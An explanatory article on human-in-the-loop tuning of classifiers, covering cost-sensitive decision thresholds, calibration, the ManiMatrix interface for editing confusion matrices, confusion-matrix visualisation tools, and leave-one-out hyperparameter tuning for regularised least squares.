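# Human-in-the-loop tuning of classifiers using performance and preference feedback

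## Why would a person need to tune a classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label an e-mail as "spam" or "good", a scan as "cancer" or "healthy", or a photograph as one of a hundred kinds of object. Nearly every classifier in practical use makes mistakes, but its builder can usually reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of another. Human-in-the-loop tuning lets a person choose that trade-off. The person reviews the classifier's performance and indicates what they would prefer, an algorithm changes the classifier based on that feedback, and the person reviews it again.

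A person needs to tune a classifier because the data alone do not determine which mistakes are worse. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that a patient can die if a cancer is missed, while a false alarm is much less serious. With junk mail, the false alarm is the worse mistake. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, built an early learning filter on the premise that losing a legitimate message is far worse than having to delete a piece of junk. Two people with the same inbox may also disagree about how much worse losing a message is.

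### From probabilities to decisions

Many classifiers calculate a probability for each case before giving an answer. Sahami and colleagues used a method called naive Bayes, which estimates from already sorted mail how often each word appears in junk and in good messages, then combines those frequencies as if the words occurred independently of one another. It might give a new message a 0.93 probability of being junk. A two-class classifier then answers "yes" if the probability is above a decision threshold, which is usually 0.5 by default. Raising the threshold leads to fewer "yes" answers, and so fewer wrong ones, but more missed cases. Hand-written filtering rules usually can't be adjusted this way because, as Sahami and colleagues objected, they give a yes or no with no degree of confidence.

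Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam. At a threshold of 0.5 it catches 80 of the spam messages and wrongly flags 18 good ones. At 0.9 it catches 60 and wrongly flags 2. A confusion matrix sets out such results by counting cases by true class (rows) and predicted class (columns). Here are the two matrices side by side:

| True class | Called spam, threshold 0.5 | Called good, threshold 0.5 | Called spam, threshold 0.9 | Called good, threshold 0.9 |
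|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (100) | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Good (900) | 18 | 882 | 2 | 898 |

A false positive is a good message labeled as spam, and a false negative is a spam message labeled as good. Raising the threshold removed 16 false positives and added 20 false negatives.

A performance metric turns the matrix into one score. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), so it is high only when both are high. The table below compares the two settings and using no filter on these metrics. The last row also assumes that losing a good message is ten times as bad as letting a spam message through.

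| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 81.6% | 96.8% | – |
| Recall | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| F1 | 80.8% | 74.1% | – |
| Total cost | 200 | 60 | 100 |

The threshold of 0.5 scores best on both accuracy and F1. But if a lost message counts as much as ten spam messages, 0.5 is more than three times as bad as 0.9 and twice as bad as using no filter. The exact weight matters little, because 0.9 is the best of the three options for any weight between 1.25 and 30. Above 30, using no filter is best.

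Something similar happens with real mail. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter of the same type on 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam and the rest from a linguistics mailing list. One version reached a precision of 99.43% and caught about 74% of the spam. But when they counted losing a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through, that version did more than four times as much harm as having no filter. They also decided against using the F-measure, the family of scores that includes F1, because its weighting is hard to relate to how harmful an error is.

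### The rule for two classes

A cost matrix is a table of numbers for how bad each kind of misclassification is. In the example, it has 10 for a false positive, 1 for a false negative and 0 for either kind of correct answer. The best threshold can be found from these numbers with a short calculation.

Let *p* be the probability that a message is spam, *a* the cost of a false positive and *b* the cost of a false negative. If the filter answers "yes", it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of that answer is (1 − *p*)*a*. If it answers "no", it is wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pb*. "Yes" is therefore at least as cheap as "no" when

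(1 − *p*)*a* ≤ *pb*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The classifier should answer "yes" when the probability of the positive class is at least the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If those costs are 10 and 1, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If missing a cancer were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1/100, and the classifier should often answer "yes" for a patient who is very probably healthy. The essential point for Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is that it can be optimal to act as if one class is true when another is more probable.

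Only the ratio of the costs affects the decisions, so costs of 100 and 10 lead to the same decisions as costs of 10 and 1. For two classes, a single number therefore captures a person's entire preference about errors. This also holds for many preferences that aren't expressed as a cost matrix. *Binary Classification with Karmic, Threshold-Quasi-Concave Metrics* analyzes a very broad class of performance metrics, including many used in practice. For all of them, the best possible classifier compares the probability with a threshold that depends on the metric.

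A builder can also account for costs earlier, by changing the training data. In the spam example, this would mean giving each good message ten times its normal weight and leaving the threshold at 0.5. Elkan proved the general formula for this reweighting, but advised against relying on it with naive Bayes and decision trees (classifiers that sort cases through a branching series of questions), because the balance of the training data has little effect on what these methods learn. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the probabilities afterwards. Moving a threshold also requires no retraining, so the person tuning the classifier can see the new confusion matrix at once. Scikit-learn, a programming library for machine learning, now includes a tool for tuning the threshold to stated gains and costs.

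### Calibration

The rule assumes that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the messages to which it gives a 0.9 probability of being spam should be spam. According to *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021), adjusting the threshold of a well-calibrated classifier can in general achieve the same outcome as training with the costs built in.

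The rule goes wrong if the filter's probabilities are not calibrated. Suppose the filter gives 100 messages a probability of 0.95, but only 80 of them are spam. Since 0.95 is above 10/11, the filter flags them all. Flagging the 20 good messages gives a loss of 200, while letting all 100 through would have given a loss of 80.

Naive Bayes treats words that tend to occur together as separate pieces of evidence, so its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, as Elkan explains. It still tends to rank cases in the right order. Ling and Sheng describe a cruder procedure that needs only this ranking. It tries many thresholds on cases whose true class is known, adds up the cost of the errors at each, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. This corrects the probabilities' effect on the decision, but somebody still has to supply the costs.

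Poor calibration also makes it hard to infer a person's preference from their threshold. Sahami and colleagues set theirs at 99.9%. They doubted that their filter's probabilities were very accurate, and judged the threshold reasonable after looking at the values the filter produced. Androutsopoulos and colleagues later converted that threshold into a cost ratio of 999 to 1. The arithmetic is right, but probably no one had weighed one lost message against 999 pieces of junk.

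### Why people struggle to state their costs

Work on cost-sensitive learning usually takes the cost matrix as given, as Ling and Sheng acknowledge, but getting one from a person can be hard. In some businesses an error costs money. Kapoor, Lee and colleagues observe in *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* that in many other settings the cost is a user's annoyance or frustration, which has no obvious unit. Most people could say that losing a good message is worse than seeing a bad one, but few could say whether it is 9 times as bad or 40.

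The answer also depends on things outside the classifier. Androutsopoulos and colleagues considered three cases in which a filter blocks a legitimate message. If the system deletes the message, they thought it reasonable to treat the error as 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through. If the system returns the message and asks the sender to try a private address, the harm is some extra work for the sender, and a ratio of 9 seemed about right to them. If the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work, the ratio can fall to 1. For the same mail and the same probabilities, these ratios give thresholds of 0.999, 0.9 and 0.5. *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* notes that when blocked mail goes into a spam folder, the harm also depends on the recipient's habits, because a good message is lost only if the recipient fails to retrieve it.

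Costs can be hard to specify correctly even when they are measured in money. Elkan found an error in the cost matrix that accompanies a well-known set of German loan applications. The matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for "refuse" should be equal. The matrix measures missed profits and losses from different baselines. This error doesn't change which loans the bank should make. If a repaid loan counts as a gain of 1 and a refusal as 0, the bank should still lend when the probability of repayment is at least 5/6. But the error does distort the totals, which a bank would want in order to judge whether the classifier is worth having.

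Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 4%, but a $20 payment only at about 34%, so no fixed threshold is right for both.

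The size of the cost matrix is another difficulty, since *c* classes require *c*² entries. Two classes need only four, which reduce to one ratio. Sorting handwritten digits takes 100, and sorting photographs into 101 kinds of object takes 10,201, or 10,100 if correct answers have zero cost. With more than two classes, a single threshold is also not enough. For each possible label, the classifier has to multiply the probability of every true class by the cost of the resulting error and add up the products, then choose the label with the lowest sum. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the costs and the model interact in ways that even experts often cannot predict, so a person who alters one entry may unintentionally change other parts of the confusion matrix.

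### Settings beyond the threshold

The threshold is applied to a finished model, but hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training, and they shape the model itself. Examples are the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple) and the number of words a spam filter uses. Hyperparameters can matter as much as the threshold. At the cost ratio of 999, Androutsopoulos and colleagues tried every vocabulary size from 50 to 700 words in steps of 50, and the filter did better than no filter only at 300 words. At every other size it lost at least one good message, and losing even one at that ratio is enough to cancel the filter's benefit.

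They doubted that anyone could find the right size in practice. Another reason for caution is overfitting, in which a model, or the person tuning it, fits chance features of the data at hand and performance on new data suffers. Someone who tries fourteen settings and keeps the best one may have found a good setting or may have been lucky with those particular messages. The usual protection is held-out data, which researchers keep out of training and tuning and use only for a final test. When data are scarce, they often use cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test.

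People also overfit when they tune classifiers by hand. In *EnsembleMatrix*, Talbot, Lee and colleagues (2009) asked volunteers from a software company to combine eight existing image classifiers into a better one for 101 kinds of object. The volunteers worked with cross-validated results from half of the images and never saw the other half. One participant had one of the highest accuracies on the visible half but did less well on the hidden half, because he had divided the classes into groups too small to be representative. He recognized the mistake immediately, but only after seeing his result on the hidden half.

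### What a person can contribute

In interactive machine learning, a person sees a model's results and corrects the model in short, repeated cycles. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) surveys what people contribute to this process. Most commonly, they provide labels, which tell the system which class a case belongs to. They can also share what they know about features, the properties of a case that the classifier uses. In one system the paper describes, a user could see that the classifier associated the word "job" with news more than with résumés, and could correct the association directly. A third kind of contribution, and the subject here, is preferences about performance. The person says which errors they would accept more of to have fewer of another kind.

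Labels and knowledge about features cannot replace such preferences. A label records that a message is good, but not how much losing it would hurt. Two people could agree on the label of every message in an inbox and still want different thresholds.

In early systems, people tuned classifiers mostly to make them more accurate. In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2001) had people build decision trees by eye. The user chose two attributes, looked at the cases on a scatter plot, and drew polygons around groups of points to split them. The results could be competitive with those of learning algorithms when a few attributes carried most of the information, but fell behind when many attributes interacted. *Interactive Machine Learning*, by Fails and Olsen (2003), described a cycle of training, viewing and correcting. In their tool, Crayons, the user paints parts of an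 image as foreground or background, sees how the classifier labels the whole image, and paints again where it failed. In the study by Talbot and colleagues, participants adjusted the weight of each image classifier and split the confusion matrix into groups of classes to treat separately. Five of them averaged 87.8% on the held-out images, against about 65% for the best single classifiers and 87.82% for the best published combination. The goal was still overall accuracy, which Kapoor and colleagues named as the difference from their own 2010 system, ManiMatrix, where the user edits the confusion matrix to show which errors should become rarer. Later work on metric elicitation infers the same kind of preference from a person's choices between pairs of classifiers.

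## How can a person steer a classifier by editing its confusion matrix?

Kapoor and colleagues built ManiMatrix at Microsoft Research for people who can tell which errors bother them but would struggle to assign numerical costs to them. The person clicks on a cell of the confusion matrix to ask for one more or one fewer case in it. The program looks for a cost matrix that gives this result, without showing it to the person, then reclassifies every case and redraws the confusion matrix quickly enough for the person to click again at once.

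### Clicks, locks and undo

In the ManiMatrix example, a classifier labels days as rainy, cloudy or sunny for someone planning a party. It mislabels six cloudy days as rainy. When the user moves the pointer over the cell for those errors, a green up arrow and a red down arrow appear. Clicking the down arrow once requests a count of five, and holding the button down repeats the request. After each change, ManiMatrix colors cells green if their counts rose and red if they fell, with a stronger color for a larger change.

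A click typically changes several cells. The number of cloudy days is fixed, so a cloudy day that leaves the "rain" column must move to another column in the same row, either as a correct answer or as a different mistake. Other rows can also change, because the new costs apply to every day.

A user who cares where the cases go can set a direction lock by holding the Control key and clicking an arrow. For example, an upward lock on the cell for cloudy days classified as cloudy biases the program toward turning mistakes into correct answers. In a demonstration by Kapoor and colleagues, the same down click moved many more cloudy days into the correct cell with this lock than without it. A lock is only a hint, so the count in the locked cell can still move the wrong way.

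Clicking a cell's value down and then up may not restore the original matrix. Several confusion matrices can satisfy the same request, and ManiMatrix tries to find one close to the matrix currently on screen. It therefore has undo and redo commands. The patent on the method, *Interactive Optimization of the Behavior of a System* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2014), adds a slider for returning to any earlier state and describes a version for images in which the user drags thumbnails between cells.

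### The rule for more than two classes

ManiMatrix leaves the trained model alone and changes only how its probabilities become labels. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a case belongs to class *i*, and let Costᵢⱼ be the cost of calling it *j* when its true class is *i*. The expected cost of answering *j*, which Kapoor and colleagues call the risk, is

Riskⱼ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Costᵢⱼ,

where Σᵢ means the sum over all classes *i*. The classifier gives the label with the lowest risk. If every correct answer costs 0 and every mistake costs 1, which are the starting values the patent suggests, the risk of a label is one minus its probability. The classifier then simply picks the most probable class.

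Suppose the model gives a cloudy day a probability of 0.45 for rain, 0.40 for cloud and 0.15 for sun. With the starting costs, the risk of predicting rain is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, compared with 0.60 for cloud and 0.85 for sun, so the classifier wrongly predicts rain.

If only the cost of calling a cloudy day rainy changes, from 1 to *x*, the risk of "rain" becomes 0.40*x* + 0.15. This exceeds the risk of "cloud", 0.60, when *x* is above 1.125, and the classifier then labels the day correctly. But the same change also affects rainy days. For a rainy day with probabilities of 0.48 for rain, 0.42 for cloud and 0.10 for sun, the risk of "rain" is 0.42*x* + 0.10 and the risk of "cloud" is 0.58. Once *x* passes about 1.143, the classifier wrongly calls this day cloudy.

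| Cost of calling a cloudy day rainy | Label for the cloudy day | Label for the rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | rain (wrong) | rain (right) |
| 1.13 | cloud (right) | rain (right) |
| 1.20 | cloud (right) | cloud (wrong) |

A person typing in costs would have to enter a value within a range less than 0.02 wide to correct the first day without getting the second wrong, and the screen would not show where that range was. ManiMatrix searches for it by taking the smallest step that fulfills the request.

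A full cost matrix offers many more ways to fulfill it. Adding the same amount to every entry in a row raises all the risks equally, and multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number scales them all, so neither changes any label. For *c* classes, this leaves *c*² − *c* − 1 numbers that matter. That is one number for two classes, matching the single threshold described earlier, but five for three classes and 29 for six.

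### How a click becomes a new cost matrix

The number of cases in a cell is a poor guide for a search, because most small changes in a cost change no label at all. Kapoor and colleagues therefore describe each case by a quantity that changes smoothly. The current state of a case has one entry for each class:

*o*ⱼ = exp(−Riskⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−Riskₖ).

This formula, called the softmax, turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Here, the label with the lowest risk gets the largest entry. For the cloudy day in the example, the entries for rain, cloud and sun are 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28.

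The program also gives each case a target state *t*, which depends on the click:

- After an up click in row *i* and column *j*, the target for cases whose true class is *i* is 1 in position *j* and 0 everywhere else.
- After a down click in that cell, the target for the affected cases is their current state with entry *j* set to 0.
- For all other cases, the target is the current state.

A direction lock sets targets the same way a click in that direction does. *Performance and Preferences* (Kapoor, Lee and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up that uses the same clicks to choose hyperparameters, specifies more exactly which cases a click affects. An up click affects the cases of class *i* not yet labeled *j*, and a down click affects those already labeled *j*.

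An objective function then measures how close the current states are to the targets. For each case it is the negative of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

−Σₖ *t*ₖ log(*t*ₖ / *o*ₖ).

A term with a target of 0 counts as 0. The program tries to increase the sum of this quantity over all cases. The target for a down click is not a probability distribution, because its entries add up to less than 1. The 2012 version corrects this by dividing the target equally among the other classes. Both versions push the case away from the unwanted label.

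To increase the objective, the program needs its gradient, which states how fast the objective changes with each cost. The targets stay fixed during this calculation, so for one case only the sum Σₖ *t*ₖ log *o*ₖ can change. By the definition of the current state,

log *o*ₖ = −Riskₖ − log Σₘ exp(−Riskₘ).

When Riskⱼ rises slightly, the last term raises the logarithm of every entry at the rate *o*ⱼ. The first term lowers the logarithm of entry *j* alone, at the rate 1. Weighting these changes by the targets gives *o*ⱼ*T* − *t*ⱼ, where *T* is the sum of the target's entries. Since Costᵢⱼ contributes to Riskⱼ in proportion to *p*ᵢ, the gradient for that cost is

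Σ *p*ᵢ (*o*ⱼ*T* − *t*ⱼ), summed over all cases.

After an up click, *T* is 1 and the target for the wanted label is 1, so the expression in brackets is negative for that label and positive for the others. Moving along the gradient lowers the cost of the wanted label and raises the cost of the others. After a down click, the signs reverse and the cost of the unwanted label rises. The factor *p*ᵢ makes the change largest in the rows of the classes to which the model assigns high probability for the affected cases.

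For a case that the click doesn't concern, *T* is 1 and *t*ⱼ equals *o*ⱼ, so its contribution is zero. Kapoor and colleagues give these cases their current state as a target to keep the rest of the matrix stable. But because ManiMatrix takes only one gradient step per click, these targets don't affect the step's direction. The program doesn't take into account that the rainy day in the example is close to being misclassified. Stability has to come from a short step or from the user's locks, which do affect the direction because they give other cases targets of their own.

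### Finding the size of the step

The program multiplies the gradient by a step size and adds the result to the costs. It finds the step size by binary search, trying a longer step if the clicked cell changes by too little and a shorter one if it changes by too much, until the cell's count has changed by exactly one. Locks influence the direction of the step, but the search checks only the clicked cell, so a lock cannot rule out a step size.

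In the weather example, suppose the cloudy day is the only one that the classifier calls rainy, and the user clicks the down arrow in that cell. The gradient changes all nine costs. Any step size between about 0.356 and 0.412 corrects the cloudy day and keeps the rainy one. A step of 0.36 produces these costs:

| True class | Called rain | Called cloud | Called sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.038 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
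| Cloud | 1.034 | −0.019 | 0.985 |
| Sun | 1.013 | 0.993 | −0.006 |

This matrix would be an odd statement of somebody's values, because it puts a small cost on correctly calling a rainy day rainy and a small reward on correctly calling a cloudy day cloudy. Subtracting each row's diagonal entry from the whole row would restore the zeros without changing any label, and the cost of calling a cloudy day rainy would then be 1.05. But that figure still reflects how little the program had to change to move one day, not how much the user minds the error, so the final costs shouldn't be read as the user's own valuation.

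If the search finds no suitable step, ManiMatrix reports that the request is infeasible. Sometimes no cost matrix could satisfy the request. For example, two days with identical probabilities always get the same label, so no set of costs can give them different labels, whether both are cloudy or one is cloudy and the other rainy. In other cases, a suitable cost matrix may exist outside the one direction the program searched. The notice is the same either way, so users can't conclude from it that the classifier has reached its limit.

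The user edits a confusion matrix of leave-one-out results, in which each case was classified by a model trained on all the others. The matrix therefore shows how the model does on cases it wasn't trained on, although repeated edits to the same matrix can still lead to overfitting.

### ManiMatrix against typing in the costs

Kapoor and colleagues tested the system against a program called CostMatrix, which showed the confusion matrix next to an editable cost matrix. Users typed in one or more costs, which the researchers suggested keeping between 0 and 2, and pressed a button to see the result.

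The 16 participants came from a software company's mailing list for people interested in machine learning. Eight were researchers, four interns and four developers, and all had worked on at least one machine learning project. In a 2×2×2 within-subjects design, every participant worked under all eight combinations of interface, color feedback (present or absent) and problem size. The small problem had three classes of newsgroup messages, and the large one had six classes of photographs.

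In one kind of task, participants had to match a target confusion matrix that the researchers had made by randomly changing the costs. In the other, they had to raise or lower the counts in certain cells as far as possible, for instance to separate two groups of classes. They had two minutes for each small problem and four for each large one.

For tasks with a target matrix, the researchers measured quality gain as the reduction in distance to the target. For the other tasks, they used the total change in the relevant cells. They divided both measures by the number of cases to make problems of different sizes comparable.

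| Average result | ManiMatrix | CostMatrix |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 103.7 seconds | 141.8 seconds |
| Tasks stopped by the time limit, per participant | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Quality gain | 14.4% | 9.7% |
| Operations per task | 87.9 | 13.6 |
| Uses of undo per task | 7.0 | 2.9 |

The differences in time and quality were both statistically significant. The measured difference in time may understate the real one, because the researchers counted tasks that ran out of time as finishing at the limit, and people ran out of time about twice as often with CostMatrix. Larger problems slowed people down significantly when they typed in costs but not when they used ManiMatrix.

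The number of operations is harder to interpret. With each click in ManiMatrix, a person asks for one case to move, while a single run of CostMatrix can apply several new costs at once. The higher count for ManiMatrix shows that people took many small steps and saw a result after each, as the system was designed to let them do, but not that they explored six times as many useful options.

Participants' behavior and comments help explain the results. With CostMatrix, they could reduce a cell's count fairly well by giving it a high cost, but had trouble increasing a count and even more trouble improving several cells at once. Several held their fingers on the screen to keep track of which cost belonged to which cell. With ManiMatrix, they looked for the cell furthest from the goal and clicked until the difference shrank. Most used at least one lock frequently, especially on the large problem,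 though a few gave up on locks after a couple of trials.

Color feedback had no significant effect on performance, but 12 of the 16 participants said it was helpful. Several reported that without it they used undo and redo to compare the old and new counts. Others found the colors distracting, and one wanted them only on the cells with locks, since those were the ones that mattered.

Participants also made about five requests per task that the program could not satisfy. Kapoor and colleagues consider this reasonable for people testing the model's limits, but leave better handling of such requests to future work.

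### What the comparison measured

The researchers supplied every goal, so the study shows that people can reach a given target with ManiMatrix, but not that they can use it to discover which errors they would rather have. A real user has no target matrix to match and must decide after each click whether correcting three cloudy days is worth misclassifying two more rainy ones.

The target matrices were also easier to reach than real users' goals in one respect. The researchers produced them by changing costs, so at least one cost matrix was certain to reproduce each target. A person may want a result that no cost matrix can produce.

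Even with a stated goal, people sometimes went past their best confusion matrix and finished with a worse one. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also compared the best matrix that people reached at any point in a task, and ManiMatrix again did significantly better. In these tasks, a program could have saved the best matrix automatically by scoring each one against the goal. When only the user knows the goal, the user has to recognize the best matrix and go back to it. The slider in the patent would make that easier.

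The participants' background also limits the result. ManiMatrix was meant for people who build systems with machine learning but have little expertise in it. All of the participants had done such work before and probably knew how to read a confusion matrix. The study doesn't show how well someone would do if they first had to learn what the rows and columns represent.

The researchers measured quality on the same matrix that participants were editing. They expected the improvements to carry over to new cases because the matrix contained leave-one-out results, but they didn't test this in the study. The best-supported finding is that people who know some machine learning get closer to a specified confusion matrix, in less time, by editing the matrix than by typing in costs.

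### When a program can do the tuning

For tasks like these, a comparison with automatic search would also have been useful. Once a goal is precise enough for researchers to score, a program can search for a way to meet it without a person clicking. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino, 2025) describes a method that does this with one threshold per class. The classifier chooses the class whose probability exceeds its threshold by the most. If all the thresholds are equal, this is the usual rule of choosing the most probable class.

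The thresholds must add up to 1, so with three classes there are only two numbers to choose, compared with the five that matter in a cost matrix. The program tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest score on validation data, which are cases set aside for tuning. For a classifier that sorted images of sunspots into three types, it tried 20,301 combinations. The combination chosen for the highest average F1 across the classes raised that score on separate test images from 0.853 to 0.878.

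Gains on the validation data didn't always carry over to the test data. On retinal scans with four classes, tuning raised validation F1 from 0.821 to 0.836 but lowered test F1 from 0.838 to 0.782. Marchetti and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different mix of classes in the two sets. Nearly half of the validation scans were normal, while the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. On two other collections, with nine and ten classes, the test scores hardly changed.

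Someone still has to choose the score before such a search can begin. F1 averaged over classes gives every class the same weight, which a doctor may not want for retinal scans. ManiMatrix is for people who don't have a formula but can say whether one confusion matrix is better than another. An automatic search could also provide a starting point for a person to adjust in ManiMatrix.

### Seeing the errors when there are many classes

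Editing a confusion matrix becomes harder as the number of classes grows. A matrix for six classes has 36 cells and fits easily on a screen, but matrices for larger problems soon become too big. In their 2012 experiments, Kapoor and colleagues used only ten of a collection's 101 classes at a time because they found the full matrix hard to interact with. Later researchers have mostly worked on how the matrix is displayed. Their tools help people find a classifier's errors but don't change its decisions.

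*Squares* (Ren, Amershi and colleagues, 2016) replaces the confusion matrix with a display that gives each class a column and draws individual cases as small boxes, placed by the classifier's score. A user can see whether a mistake was a near miss or a confident error, which a count in a cell cannot show, and can open the case behind a box. In a controlled comparison, practitioners judged a classifier's performance faster and more accurately with Squares than with a confusion matrix.

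The scores are useful for steering a classifier because a small change in the costs will move the near misses. A display of scores could therefore show in advance which requests need only a small change. But the participants only read results and didn't change them, so the comparison doesn't show that Squares would make steering easier. Doknic, Möller and Kralj (2025), in *MLMC*, also consider the side-by-side, color-coded layout of Squares impractical for a large number of classes.

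For *NEO*, Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2022) first surveyed 20 people at Apple who worked on classification. Nine had classes that formed a hierarchy, such as apples within fruit within food, and eleven wanted to see other metrics next to the matrix. Their tool, Neo, keeps the familiar matrix but lets a user collapse a group of related classes into one row and one column. If lemons and oranges become "citrus", Neo adds up their cells, and mistaking a lemon for an orange counts as correct. The user can expand the group again or view it on its own.

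In one demonstration, Görtler and colleagues explored the errors of an image classifier with 1,000 classes in this way. They started with the broadest groups and examined each in turn. The classifier did well on a group of cloths and towels, so they moved on. Within a group of landscapes, most classes had at least 91% accuracy, but a subgroup for shores had 88%. The classifier confused lakesides and seasides with each other, as one might expect, but also with sandbars and promontories, which belong to a different branch of the hierarchy.

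As a classifier improves, correct answers pile up on the diagonal, and if color represents the number of cases, the few remaining errors become almost invisible. Neo can also leave the diagonal out of the color scale or convert each row into shares of its true class. Görtler and colleagues converted the rows for a classifier that identifies the parts of an app's screen, such as text, icons and checkboxes. The data contained about 42,000 pieces of text and 18,000 icons, which dominated the colors. After the conversion, they could see that the classifier often confused selected checkboxes with icons.

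These shares would also matter to a person using ManiMatrix. With each click, the user asks for a change of one case, which is trivial out of 42,000 cases but not out of 50. Someone who looks only at counts might give up a large share of a rare class for a barely noticeable improvement in a common one.

The evidence for Neo is three worked scenarios, with no controlled comparison. Neo also depends on having a class hierarchy to collapse, and Görtler and colleagues acknowledge that a matrix with more than 100 classes and no hierarchy remains a problem.

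The matrix grows even faster when a case can have several labels, such as a sound recording that contains both a child and a woman, because each combination of labels needs its own row and column. In a test by Doknic and colleagues, seven labels occurred in 80 combinations, which produced a matrix of 6,400 cells. Their alternative, MLMC, shows a bar for each label's F1 and a scatter plot of precision against recall.

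Six participants answered five questions about a set of classifiers with each display. With the matrix in a spreadsheet, they took between two and a half and seven and a half minutes per question and got 19 of 30 answers right. With MLMC, they took less than a minute per question and got 29 right. The study was very small, and a spreadsheet of 6,400 cells is a weak baseline. The bars and the scatter plot also show that a classifier often misses a label, but not which label it gives instead, so they lack what ManiMatrix depends on, a cell that the user can click on when one particular confusion is the problem.

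## Can the same clicks choose a model's hyperparameters?

ManiMatrix changes only the costs applied to a trained model's probabilities, so it helps little when the model itself is poor. Changing the hyperparameters alters the model's scores, and may separate two cases that no cost matrix could. It can also reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. *Performance and Preferences*, the 2012 follow-up by Kapoor and colleagues, uses the same interface to tune hyperparameters. The person still clicks on a confusion matrix of leave-one-out results, but each click now adjusts how the model is trained.

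The usual way to choose hyperparameters is to try many combinations and keep the most accurate. Kapoor and colleagues object that several combinations may tie. Suppose one setting gives 10 false positives and 2 false negatives, and another gives 2 false positives and 10 false negatives. Their accuracy is identical, so a program that keeps whichever it tried first chooses arbitrarily. A person looking at the two confusion matrices may clearly prefer one.

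### Kernels and their settings

The method is for kernel classifiers, which compare each new case with the training cases. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two cases are. To score a new case for a class, the classifier multiplies the new case's similarity to each training case by a learned weight, then adds up the results. It assigns the class with the highest score.

A popular choice is the RBF kernel (for "radial basis function"). One common form is

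exp(−*d*² / σ²),

where *d* is the distance between the two cases and σ is the kernel width. Identical cases have a similarity of 1. At a distance of 1, the similarity is about 0.02 if the width is 0.5, but 0.89 if the width is 3. With a narrow kernel only close neighbors count, so the classifier can draw an intricate boundary around individual training cases and may overfit. With a wide kernel the boundary is smoother and may miss real structure. The other setting is the strength of regularisation, written λ.

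Other kernels suit other shapes. *Notes on Regularized Least Squares* (Rifkin and Lippert, 2007) lists a linear kernel, which produces straight boundaries, and a polynomial kernel, which can produce curved ones. A builder who doesn't know which to use can add several together, each multiplied by its own weight. This is useful for clicking because the program needs settings that it can change by small amounts. It can lower a weight from 0.5 to 0.49, for example, whereas it can't replace a linear kernel with a polynomial one in small steps without such weights.

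### Leave-one-out results without retraining

As in ManiMatrix, a click gives each case a target, and the program takes the smallest step toward the targets that changes the clicked cell by one. But every change of settings produces a different model, so the program needs new leave-one-out scores for each step size it tries. With 3,000 training cases, computing these scores directly means training 3,000 models per step size. The program also needs the gradients of the scores to determine which way to move the settings.

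One type of kernel classifier, regularised least squares, avoids the retraining. It learns its weights by minimizing the squared differences between scores and labels, plus a penalty of strength λ. Let *K* be the table of similarities between every pair of training cases, and let *y* be the list of labels for one class, for example 1 for its members and −1 for all other cases. Adding λ to each diagonal entry of *K* gives the matrix *G*, and the learned weights are *G*⁻¹*y*. The score that case *i* would get from a model trained on all the other cases is then

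*f*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − [*G*⁻¹*y*]ᵢ / [*G*⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

where [*G*⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the *i*th diagonal entry of the inverse. Inverting a single matrix therefore gives the exact leave-one-out score of every case.

Rifkin and Lippert derive this from a neat observation. Suppose we already knew *f*ᵢ and put it in place of the true label *y*ᵢ. Training on all the cases would then produce the same model as training without case *i*, because that model already fits the new label perfectly. So the leave-one-out model differs from the ordinary one only through a change in one label. In this method the scores depend on the labels in a fixed, linear way: the list of ordinary scores is *Hy*, where *H* = *KG*⁻¹. If *s*ᵢ is the ordinary score of case *i*, then

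*f*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ = *H*ᵢᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ).

Solving for *f*ᵢ, and using the fact that *H* equals the identity matrix minus λ*G*⁻¹, gives the formula above.

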